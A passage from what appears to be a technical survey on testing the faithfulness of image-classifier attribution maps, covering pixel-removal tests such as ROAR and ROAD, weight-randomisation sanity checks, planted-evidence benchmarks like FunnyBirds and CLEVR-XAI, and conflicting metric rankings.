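The left side is the information about the class in the altered image, which is what the test measures. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The last is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. If the holes have a recognisable colour, the altered image reveals the mask, so the last term is zero and the test measures all of the mask's information about the class.

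The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, without any pixel values. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the complete images.

They address this by making the missing pixels hard to detect. The program fills each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels by their exact averages.

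Rong and colleagues compared eight mapping methods on CIFAR-10, and used rank correlation to measure how well different versions of the test agreed on their order:

| Versions compared | Constant colour | Noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first or least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first or least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
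| With or without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When deleted pixels were filled with a constant colour and the classifier was retrained, the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients ranked best of four variants if the least relevant pixels were deleted first, but worst if the most relevant were deleted first. When the pixels were filled by interpolation instead, it ranked best in both cases.

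Because retraining hardly changed the methods' ranking any more, Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the result ROAD (RemOve And Debias). Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of the 65 minutes that ROAR needed. ROAD also tests the original classifier rather than a retrained one, which answers the main objection to ROAR. But interpolation may restore some of the deleted evidence, especially in small holes, since adjacent pixels are often similar (on CIFAR-10, their correlation is 0.89). That would also explain why blurry maps still have an advantage.

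### Getting the classifier used to holes

*F-Fidelity* (2024) is a compromise between ROAR and ROAD. The experimenter fine-tunes the classifier once, on images with randomly chosen parts hidden. The maps don't affect which parts are hidden, so the shape of the hidden parts can't reveal the class. The test then hides randomly chosen parts of the region that a map marks, so that the altered images resemble the fine-tuning images. The same fine-tuned network works for all the maps, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each mapping method and each level of removal.

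Checking such a test requires maps whose correct order is already known. *F-Fidelity* creates them by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the output of one explanation method. A good test should rank these maps from least to most noisy. On images, time series and text, the paper's own test did this more reliably than earlier ones. Its results could also be used to infer the size of the true explanation, if the explanation method was faithful before the noise was added.

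This is better evidence than most such tests have, but distinguishing a map from a noisier copy of itself is easier than comparing a speckled gradient map with a smooth Grad-CAM map. The fine-tuned network is also not exactly the network being explained, though it is much closer than one trained from scratch.

### Adversarial pixels instead of blank ones

Another way to avoid holes is to alter the important pixels so slightly that the picture still looks normal. An adversarial attack does this by calculating a small change that makes a classifier err. Nieradzik and colleagues use the simplest kind, which moves every colour value by one grey level in the direction that increases the classifier's error. They then undo the change pixel by pixel, starting with those the map ranks highest. A map scores better if the class probability recovers faster.

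As a check, they included two maps that don't depend on the classifier. One was random numbers, which should rank last, and the other was the output of an edge detector, which should rank second to last. They counted how often this ranking occurred over the 15 combinations of network and image collection.

| Test | Random numbers last | Edge detector second to last |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 | 3 |
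| Insertion into a black image | 11 | 4 |
| Insertion into a blurred image | 12 | 12 |
| One-grey-level attack | 15 | 15 |

The attack also gave the smoothest curves, with 97 per cent of the steps going in the expected direction. It seems to avoid most of the damage that holes cause.

However, the attack has its own bias, which favors gradient maps. It computes the change from the gradient, so it acts most strongly where the gradient is large, and gradient maps mark those same places. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient came first and second in this test, but with insertion into a blurred image, the plain gradient was the worst of the 14 methods. The attack is probably best understood as a test of sensitivity, because it doesn't remove any evidence. A picture that differs by one grey level still shows the whole dog.

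Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, use a stronger attack. Their program, Adversarial Information Masking (AIM), makes an altered copy of the whole image, with changes just large enough to reduce the classifier's accuracy to about chance. It then copies pixels from this version into the original, either the most relevant first or the least relevant first. The main result is the area between the two accuracy curves:

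ABC = (1/K) · Σₖ (accuracy, least relevant first − accuracy, most relevant first) / (accuracy on intact images − accuracy on fully altered images)

A random map should score zero, since its two orders are equally uninformative. Hsieh and colleagues compared AIM with a constant fill of zero and with the interpolation from ROAD. They used three convolutional networks on ImageNet, photographs of pets, and brain scans. The last three rows show the rank correlation between the two curves' rankings of the methods, averaged over the networks.

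| | AIM | Interpolation | Zero fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| ABC, Integrated Gradients | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| ABC, gradient | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| ABC, random map | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Agreement, ImageNet | 0.55 | 0.78 | −0.49 |
| Agreement, pets | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.20 |
| Agreement, brain scans | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The case against filling with zero is strong because on ImageNet, a method that did well in one order tended to do badly in the other. Zero fill still passed the check with the random map as well as AIM did, so passing that check isn't enough to show that a fill is sound. AIM's advantage over interpolation is less clear. Interpolation gave more consistent results across the two orders on all three ImageNet networks, and AIM was far more consistent only on the brain scans. Hsieh and colleagues caution that agreement doesn't prove a test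 is unbiased, since interpolation may leave evidence in the image in both orders. They did not test vision transformers.

### The right output by another route

Deleting pixels can create evidence for a class as well as destroy it. Zhang and McMillan (2025) show this in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* with a method designed only to get a high insertion score. It searches for masks, each inside the next, that keep 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the picture and make the class score as high as possible, then averages them to produce the map.

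On ImageNet, the insertion area was 0.73 with VGG16 and 0.85 with ResNet-50, compared with 0.49 and 0.57 for the best existing methods. But the maps were fragmented and noisy. The program also produced a requested class from an all-black picture in 93 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the network. Since a black picture contains no evidence to reveal, the masks must have added patterns that the network recognised.

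Zhang and McMillan then tested whether the masked photographs activated the same features inside the network as the intact ones. For each photograph, they switched off channels in the last block of feature layers one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss hurt the prediction most, until the class probability had halved. They repeated the insertion test with these channels off and computed

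ρ = insertion area with the channels off / insertion area with all channels on

If the masked images depend on the same features as the original prediction, ρ should be low. For established methods, including Grad-CAM, RISE and Extremal Perturbations, ρ was between 0.36 and 0.46. For the new method, it was 0.79 on VGG16 and 0.82 on ResNet-50, so the method kept most of its insertion score without the features that had supported the original prediction. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels gave a ρ of about 0.995, so the number of missing channels cannot explain the low values.

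Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. They distinguish a map's output faithfulness, which insertion and deletion measure, from its internal faithfulness, which requires the marked pixels to act through the same features as in the intact image. A map can have output faithfulness without internal faithfulness.

The deletion test gave some warning in this case, since the new method's deletion areas of 0.19 and 0.21 were worse than those of all the established methods. A high insertion score with a poor deletion score is a reason for suspicion, but it isn't proof, because a map that marks one of several redundant regions would show the same pattern.

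Zhang and McMillan reduce the problem during the search by adding a filter that blocks any step that would push a unit's output further from its value on the intact image. The strictest version lowered ρ to 0.36 and 0.42, and the success rate on black pictures to 0.1 per cent. The insertion areas were still 0.51 and 0.59, slightly above those of the best established methods. About nine tenths of the original lead had therefore come from images that the network processed differently.

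These results mainly concern methods that optimise the test. The established methods had similar values of ρ, so the measure gives little reason to prefer one of them over another. The measure also works less well on transformers, where Zhang and McMillan hide image patches instead of switching off channels. ρ was 0.45 for the unfiltered search and 0.47 for AttnLRP, which does not optimise the insertion score. Zhang and McMillan demonstrated rerouting with black, blurred and single-colour replacements. They suggest that interpolation or small adversarial changes might limit rerouting, but they did not test either.

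## Testing a map with randomised networks and planted evidence

Deleting pixels to test a map damages the picture, which affects the result. Other tests leave the picture intact. Randomisation tests change the classifier instead, because a map that explains a classifier should change when the classifier does. In planted-evidence tests, the experimenter decides where the evidence in a picture is, then checks whether the map highlights it.

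### Random weights

An edge detector marks the places where an image's brightness changes sharply. It needs no classifier, but its output can look much like an attribution map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) concluded that nobody can tell from a map's appearance whether it depends on the classifier, and proposed a test. The experimenter replaces the weights of the last layer with random numbers, computes a new map for the same image, and compares it with the original. The experimenter then randomises the layer below as well, and continues in this way down to the first layer.

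The result depends on how the experimenter measures similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, once with the signs of the values and once without. They also compared the directions of the edges in the two maps, and computed the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches. For patches A and B at the same place in the two maps, SSIM contains the product

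(2μ_A·μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Identical patches score 1, and unrelated patches score close to 0.

On an Inception network trained on ImageNet, maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same even when every layer was random, and so did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random. The rank correlation between these maps and the originals stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed.

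The three-pixel example shows how signs can matter this much. Its last layer multiplies the ReLU's output by −1 and x₃ by 0.4. Suppose the random replacements are 0.7 and −0.2:

| | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | (0, 0, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) |
| Random last layer | (0, 0, −0.2) | (−0.35, −0.35, −0.2) |

Without signs, both methods rank the pixels exactly as before, for a correlation of 1. With signs, the correlation is −1 for both.

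### Shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether maps depend on what the network has learned about the labels. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input changed sign in many places but kept the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for genuine explanations.

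These results mattered because guided backpropagation produces some of the sharpest and most attractive maps. If it produces the same map for a working network and a broken one, it can't help anyone find the fault. Adebayo and colleagues compare such a map to one of a CT scan that stays the same even when the network is trained on scans with random diagnoses.

They trace the visible outlines to the convolutional design and to multiplication by the input. In a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. In a uniform area all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is constant there and changes at edges. This happens with any filter, including a random one. Multiplying by the input also copies the photograph's structure into the map. *Investigating sanity checks for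 saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports the explanation based on multiplication. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, Integrated Gradients maps of digits kept the digit's structure with the multiplication and looked random without it.

### When a correct map should stay the same

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a correct map may stay the same when the network is randomised. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit and a blank background. A random network also responds more to strokes than to blank background, so a correct map marks the digit for both the trained and the random network. Most ImageNet photographs similarly show one large object near the centre.

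In statistical terms the task is a confounder, because it determines both the trained weights and the test images. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare maps over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ_t (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)) · P(t | x)

S(x; M) is the map of image x for network M, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. If a method's maps don't depend on the network, the difference between S(x; M_t) and S(x; M′) is zero for every task.

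For one new task, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in half the images and trained a network to detect the deletion. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network, even on intact digits. For a second task, they joined pairs of small ImageNet pictures, one from each of two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation marked the espresso for this network, but both pictures for a random network or one trained on ordinary ImageNet.

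The evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the network. It doesn't show that the method depends on the last layers, because every comparison replaced the whole network, including the early layers. A method that ignores only the last layers would therefore also pass. Sixt and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation does ignore the last layers.

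Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, also report that guided backpropagation passed, on a small network for CIFAR-10. They randomised the layers from the input upwards and averaged the maps over repeated runs with some units switched off at random. The SSIM between the averaged maps fell to about 0.1. With shuffled labels, it was 0.25 for guided backpropagation and 0.40 for Integrated Gradients, so the maps from guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, changed more than those from Integrated Gradients, which had a mixed result.

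### Noise passes and skip connections fail

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from two tests that gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did badly on the test that randomises a network's weights. But they beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients by a wide margin on a deletion test, which replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image with blurred patches. The deletion test covered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks.

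One reason for the contradiction is that noisy maps score well on the similarity measures. If two maps are unrelated, their covariance is zero and SSIM is close to zero. For maps with values from 0 to 1, a typical spread of 0.2 and the usual constant C₂ = 0.0009, the second factor of SSIM is about 0.01. A program that ignores the classifier and prints new random numbers every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps of deep networks contain a lot of noise, which improves their scores in the same way.

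Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map can't change completely when the upper layers are randomised but the lower layers keep their trained weights. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no layer above them can, so the pixel's value should be zero both before and after the randomisation. In the three-pixel example, the ReLU is off at (1, 1, 1), so x₁ and x₂ have zero gradients whatever the weights above it. After Binder and colleagues randomised all the layers above the twelfth in a VGG-16 network, LRP maps still emphasised faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and the surface of a lake remained unimportant.

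Large outputs from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units has outputs at least ten times as large as those of another group of equal size, and the next layer's weights are random with a mean of zero. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the second group's is larger is at most about 3 per cent. Skip connections preserve even more of the lower layers' influence. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The map barely changed, which was appropriate because the network's output had barely changed either.

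These arguments apply to randomisation from the top. They are weaker for randomisation from the bottom, which destroys the strong early responses, and for a network whose weights are all random. How the random weights are drawn can also matter, according to the 2021 study of image and text classifiers. It found that all the methods it tested were sensitive to random weights, except those that modify the gradient as it passes back through the network.

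### Two repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to make the test fairer. Their smooth version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before measuring similarity, and it randomises the network from the bottom. Averaging out the noise made gradient maps look more alike before and after randomisation, so they did worse on the test. Results for guided backpropagation and the LRP rule that uses only positive weights hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounts for only a small part of the difference.

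The efficient version drops the comparison between maps altogether. It sorts a map's values into B bins and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ · log pᵢ, for i = 1 to B

where pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. The entropy is low if most values are alike and high if they are spread out. With e for the original map and ê for the map of the fully random network, the result is

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

If one bin holds 90 per cent of the original values and another holds 10 per cent, their entropy is 0.33. If randomisation spreads the values evenly over the two bins, the entropy rises to 0.69, and the result is 1.13. The idea is that a random network has nothing informative to explain, so its maps should become less orderly. On this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the order in 2018.

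The efficient test doesn't measure where in the image the values are. If the highlighted area moved from the dog to the sky but the range of values stayed the same, the map would score zero, as if the method didn't depend on the network. In some settings, the test also ranked LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad slightly below a map of random numbers, which should come last.

Hedström and colleagues then measured how reliable the three tests are. A reliable test should give stable results when the image or the network changes slightly, and different results when the change is disruptive. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test averaged 0.61 over 16 combinations of network, data set and mapping methods, the smooth version 0.62 and the efficient version 0.65. The original was never the best of the three, but the improvements are small, and all three tests are far from reliable enough to rank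 methods.

### What a pass and a failure prove

Passing the randomisation test shows that the map depends on the weights in some way. All the methods that Hedström and colleagues tested passed in this sense, but random numbers would pass too. The plant-disease paper *AgroVisNet* reports that its maps depend on the learned weights rather than just the image's edges, but those maps did worse than a random order in the deletion test.

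A map fails the test if it changes little when the network's weights are randomised, but the method isn't necessarily at fault. The comparison may have ignored signs, the network's output may have changed very little, or both networks may respond to the same object. An experimenter can check for these by keeping the signs, recording the class scores before and after randomisation, and using images with several objects. If the map still doesn't change when every weight is random, the method is useless for finding faults in the weights. Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity scores only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to choose between two methods that both pass.

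### Two classes, one image

The class-sensitivity test keeps the network and image fixed and compares the maps for different classes, such as "cat" and "dog". If the maps are always identical, the method can't explain why the classifier preferred one class to the other. Kavak and Wachinger treat class sensitivity as a separate requirement from faithfulness and from marking the object. The test checks for the weakness of LRP rules that lose class information as they propagate relevance back to the pixels.

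Lower similarity between two classes' maps isn't always better. In the three-pixel example, suppose the rival class has the score g = 0.5·x₂ + 0.4·x₃. The contributions are (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) for the first class and (0, 0.5, 0.4) for the rival. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same proportions, is 0.79. The gradients are (0, 0, 0.4) and (0, 0.5, 0.4), with a similarity of 0.62. The gradient does better on the test only because it misses x₂'s contribution to the first class, and random numbers drawn afresh for each map would do better still.

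In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) consider class sensitivity a somewhat overstated goal for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. These networks detect all the important features in an image, whatever the class, and combine them into separate scores only at the end, so the maps for different classes may legitimately look alike. They find the goal more reasonable for networks trained to recognise several objects in the same picture. The test is most convincing when the two classes correspond to different objects in the image, because the experimenter then has a reason to expect different maps.

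### Pointing at the object

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies on the object that the classifier named. Other tests measure how much of the object's outline the map covers. Both need only ordinary photographs with marked objects. They measure plausibility, so a faithful map would fail if the classifier had recognised a cow by the grass around it. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that miss a cow on a beach, and others that label an empty green hillside "a herd of sheep", which leaves the map no object to point at.

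Pointing at the centre of the picture gives good results because photographers tend to put the object there. Tests that require a match with the object's whole outline have another flaw, because a classifier may need only the head to recognise a cow.

Zimmermann and Loho's comparison on VGG16 shows that a method can score well on pointing and poorly on faithfulness. One setting of their SplitCAM method, which applies a Grad-CAM-like formula to a network split into two parts, hit the object in 94 per cent of images, the best result in the study, but its deletion score was 1.59, the same as a random map's.

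### Making a planted clue indispensable

To know what a correct map should mark, an experimenter has to control what the classifier can learn from. Adding a watermark to every picture of one class isn't enough, because the network may still use the original object. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in an earlier experiment with dogs and birds on matching backgrounds. Its designers had assumed that a correct map would mark only the background. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same pictures, it was highly accurate with the animal alone, the background alone and both together.

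Their own design makes the original picture useless:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and give each photograph a new label by the toss of a coin.
2. Alter part of every picture with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, and leave the others alone.
3. Train a network. Without the alteration, it can expect to be right only half the time, so high accuracy proves that it uses the alteration.
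4. Measure what share of the map's total absolute value lies in the region where alterations occur.

That region has to include every place an alteration could have been. If positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative picture by its empty top edge, and a map that marks that edge is then correct.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on images altered by watermarks, blur, noise, or changes of brightness or hue. They kept the 70 per cent of networks that were right on more than 95 per cent of test images, and tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on them. The share of each map's attribution inside the altered region should have been close to 100 per cent. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image, compared with the 40 per cent expected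 from a map of random numbers.

SHAP found watermarks much more reliably than the other alterations. The maps also showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction. As the networks became more accurate during training, they must have relied increasingly on the alteration, but most of the maps hardly reflected this. Only SHAP with watermarks showed a clear trend. It also marked large watermarks more strongly than small ones, although people need the most help with artefacts that are hard to see.

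In a further experiment, the new labels agreed with the original ones with a probability r between 0.5 and 1. For a perfect classifier, a Shapley division of the accuracy gives the alteration a share of at least 1.5 − r, or 70 per cent when r = 0.8. SHAP followed the expected decline as r rose for watermarks, but not for other alterations. Although SHAP approximates Shapley values, it divides the score for one image rather than the accuracy over a data set, so the two needn't agree.

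The 100 per cent target is also too strict for some alterations. To detect that a region is unusually bright, a network may have to compare it with its surroundings, which then act as suppressors, so a faithful map would give them some credit. This doesn't explain the poor results with watermarks, which a network can recognise without using the rest of the image.

### Questions about rendered objects

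CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, uses computer-generated scenes instead of photographs. Each scene shows 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question about it, such as the colour of the small cube, and chooses one of 28 answers. The program that generates the scene records which pixels belong to the objects the question is about. The benchmark has 10,000 scenes, with 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 questions that may involve comparing or counting several.

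The question determines which object matters, so a program that outlines everything in the scene would do badly. The experimenter doesn't alter the images or the network, and the images resemble those used in training. Two scores measure the result. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that lies on the right objects. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lies on those objects, where K is the number of pixels the objects cover. Neither score requires the map to fill the outline evenly.

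Arras and colleagues compared ten methods on a Relation Network, a design that processes pairs of places in the scene, and some of their conclusions contradicted earlier comparisons. The assumed right answer is more reliable here than in the pointing game, because the grey background contains no useful information for the network. It could still be wrong, because a network that works with pairs may compare the small cube with a large one to tell which is small. A map that credits both cubes would then be faithful but score lower.

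### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, determine what a correct map should show by experimenting on the classifier. Their cartoon birds have five removable parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They selected 50 species from 2,592 possible combinations of parts and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varied lighting, viewpoints and background objects. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so removing a beak doesn't produce an unfamiliar kind of image. The network learns to accept every species that fits an incomplete bird's remaining parts.

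The experimenter removes one part at a time, records the drop in the score, and correlates the drops with the map's total value on each part. In other tests, the experimenter keeps or removes all the parts the map marks as important and checks whether the prediction stays the same. To pass the class sensitivity test, the maps for different species must emphasise the parts specific to each. Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods.

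Removing one part at a time still misses redundant evidence, such as a beak and a tail that each suffice to identify the species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their reference values assume a simplified classifier that handles each part separately. A further test partly makes up for this by listing every set of parts that is enough to identify the species and giving a map full marks if it covers any one of them. A map could pass this test by marking every part, so a separate test penalises it for marking parts that don't matter.

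### Suppressors and disconnected cells

XAI-TRIS, which Benedict Clark, Rick Wilming and Stefan Haufe published in 2023, adds suppressors. The network has to distinguish Tetris-like shapes on a background of plain noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels share noise, so a network can use background pixels next to a shape as suppressors, subtracting them to detect the shape more accurately. The benchmark has one linear task and three non-linear ones, including an exclusive-or task. Many popular methods did no better than random maps or edge detectors, because they assigned importance to background pixels that had no statistical association with the label.

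The benchmark counts such credit as an error, although it is faithful if the network really subtracts the background.

Sukrut Rao, Moritz Böhle and Bernt Schiele removed this ambiguity in 2022. They arranged several photographs in a grid. In their strictest test, they had the network process each cell separately and connected the class score to only one cell. The other cells cannot affect that score, so any credit they receive is an error under every definition of a pixel score.

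Grad-CAM can fail this test because it averages gradients across cells. Suppose there are four cells and one channel, with a value of 2 in every cell. The gradient is 4 in the connected cell and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to a weight of 1 and produces the map (2, 2, 2, 2), which gives three quarters of the credit to cells that don't affect the score. LayerCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient and produces (8, 0, 0, 0). The plain gradient also passes, since it is zero wherever there is no connection. The test therefore catches gross errors but doesn't measure how well a map divides the credit within the connected cell. Hesse and colleagues add that a grid of photographs is out of distribution for a network trained on single pictures. That matters for tests with ordinary networks, but not for the disconnected cells, because their influence is zero for any image.

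### From planted evidence to real photographs

Recent work still uses artificial pictures because natural ones have no known right answer. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Some shapes are very small, which is hard for methods whose maps consist of large blobs. The scenes contain no information about the class, so the paper counts any credit outside the shape as an error. This rule is slightly too strict, because a network may use the surroundings to separate a shape from the clutter.

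The data determine where the information is, but two equally accurate networks can use it differently. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore argues that artificial data give a trustworthy answer only when paired with a handcrafted model, whose weights the experimenter has set. *AttributionLab* (2023) also uses a fully artificial setting, and concedes that it may look primitive compared with real data and trained networks. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) reviews another approach, which replaces the trained network with explicit rules. Even with complete control, the experimenter must still choose what the map should measure, because a handcrafted model such as the three-pixel example has one correct map for sensitivity and another for contribution.

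There is little direct evidence on whether results from artificial pictures carry over to photographs. Hesse and colleagues gave their artificial birds real backgrounds and textured parts, and found that their measurements hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This is mildly reassuring, but the birds were still cartoons with five separate parts, whereas the evidence in a photograph of a bird is spread over feathers, shape and surroundings.

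Artificial tests may also be too easy. Clark and colleagues found that maps highlight a conspicuous watermark whether or not it helped in training, and they point out that planted evidence is often conspicuous too. A map may highlight an artificial lesion only because it is brighter than the surrounding tissue, and the method would then appear to have found the evidence. They call for benchmarks in which the planted feature matches the image's ordinary contrast and blends into the background.

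A method that misses a large watermark that the network must rely on is unlikely to find subtler evidence, so failing such a test probably predicts how the method will do on other data better than passing it does. Zhou and colleagues recommend first testing the method on the user's own kind of data. Before explaining an X-ray classifier, for example, its developers would train a second network on X-rays with random labels and a planted mark, and check that the chosen method finds the mark. The mark should be about as faint as the artefacts they are worried about.

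## When the tests disagree, and what theory rules out

A developer who runs several of these tests on the same maps may get a different winner from each. Some of the disagreement comes from faults in the tests, such as the damage grey patches do to a picture. But some would remain even if every test worked perfectly, because the tests measure different things.

### Conflicting rankings

Psychologists check a questionnaire by comparing the results that different examiners get with it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Richard Tomsett and colleagues applied this idea to metrics that test attribution maps. They treated each image as an examiner and checked whether a metric ranked the explanation methods in a similar order on every image, and whether metrics meant to measure the same property agreed with one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega's summary of the results, in *Navigating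 Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), is that the metrics did not measure the same notion of fidelity.

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) points out that consistency is only a minimum requirement. A metric that always gave the smoothest map the best score would be perfectly consistent but reveal nothing about the classifier. In LATEC, a benchmark published in 2024, Lukas Klein and colleagues scored 17 explanation methods on 20 metrics and found a high risk that conflicting metrics make the rankings unreliable.

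The conflict persists. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The study used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten collections of medical images, and tested only pictures the model had classified correctly. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Instability is the largest change in a map when the picture changes slightly.

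| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.575 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.773 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.501 | 0.058 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 | 0.350 |
| Guided IG | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.363 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| Gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.477 |

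Grad-CAM was the best of the 11 methods on insertion and the worst on deletion. Guided IG was the best on deletion but only seventh on insertion. Across all 11, the rank correlation between the two tests was about −0.15, so a good insertion score did not predict a good deletion score. Insertion and instability were also nearly uncorrelated, at about −0.11.

The top-ranked method also changed with the model. Averaged over all image collections and metrics, SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base, and Occlusion on CLIP. SmoothGrad ranked near the bottom on ViT-Base. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the difference between ViT-Base and CLIP to training, since the two have nearly the same design. But the versions they list for ImageNet divide the image into patches of different sizes, so training was not the only difference. Rankings also varied with the type of image. With ResNet-50,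 Grad-CAM's average rank was 2.67 on ImageNet and 7.78 on CT scans.

These average ranks are less reliable than the raw scores. Another table in the same paper lists Grad-CAM's average rank on ImageNet as 4.50 instead of 2.67. Two of the six metrics have identical values in every row, so one result counts twice. They are supposed to measure localisation, but they restore regions to a blurred picture without using the object's outline, so they are closer to insertion. On two of the medical collections, ResNet-50 assigned nearly every test image to the same class.

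Two of the paper's interpretations also need caution. It reports that infidelity hardly differed between methods and concludes that stability distinguishes them. But the program rescaled every map to between 0 and 1, which removes the signs and sizes that infidelity is meant to test. The paper also attributes occlusion's perfect stability on ResNet-50 to the fixed order in which the square moves. A fixed procedure gives the same map for the same picture, but not necessarily for a slightly different one, and the same procedure had an instability of 0.467 on ViT-Base.

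Even a reliable average may not apply to a particular photograph. On ImageNet, the average insertion scores of Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad differed by only 0.07, while the standard deviation between photographs was 0.19 for Grad-CAM and 0.23 for SmoothGrad. The method with the lower average therefore probably scored higher on many photographs.

### The three parts of a faithfulness test

Shanklin and colleagues explain the disagreement by taking the tests apart. Each test, they argue, consists of a set of comparisons between the image and altered versions of it, a rule for judging each comparison, and a way of combining the judgements into one number. For an explanation e, they write this as

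Faith(e) = A[ℓ(ω)], for comparisons ω drawn from ν

where ν is the set of comparisons with their weights, ℓ is the rule and A is the way of combining. They rewrite eight existing criteria in this form. The table gives five of them, with x for the image, x′ for the altered version and f for the score.

| Criterion | Altered version x′ | Rule | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | marked pixels removed | f(x) − f(x′) should be large | one comparison |
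| Sufficiency | only marked pixels kept | f(x) − f(x′) should be small | one comparison |
| AOPC | top-ranked regions removed, in growing numbers | f(x) − f(x′) should be large | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of equal size removed | drop should go with the sum of the map's values | correlation |
| Infidelity | random changes | drop should equal the map's prediction | mean squared error |

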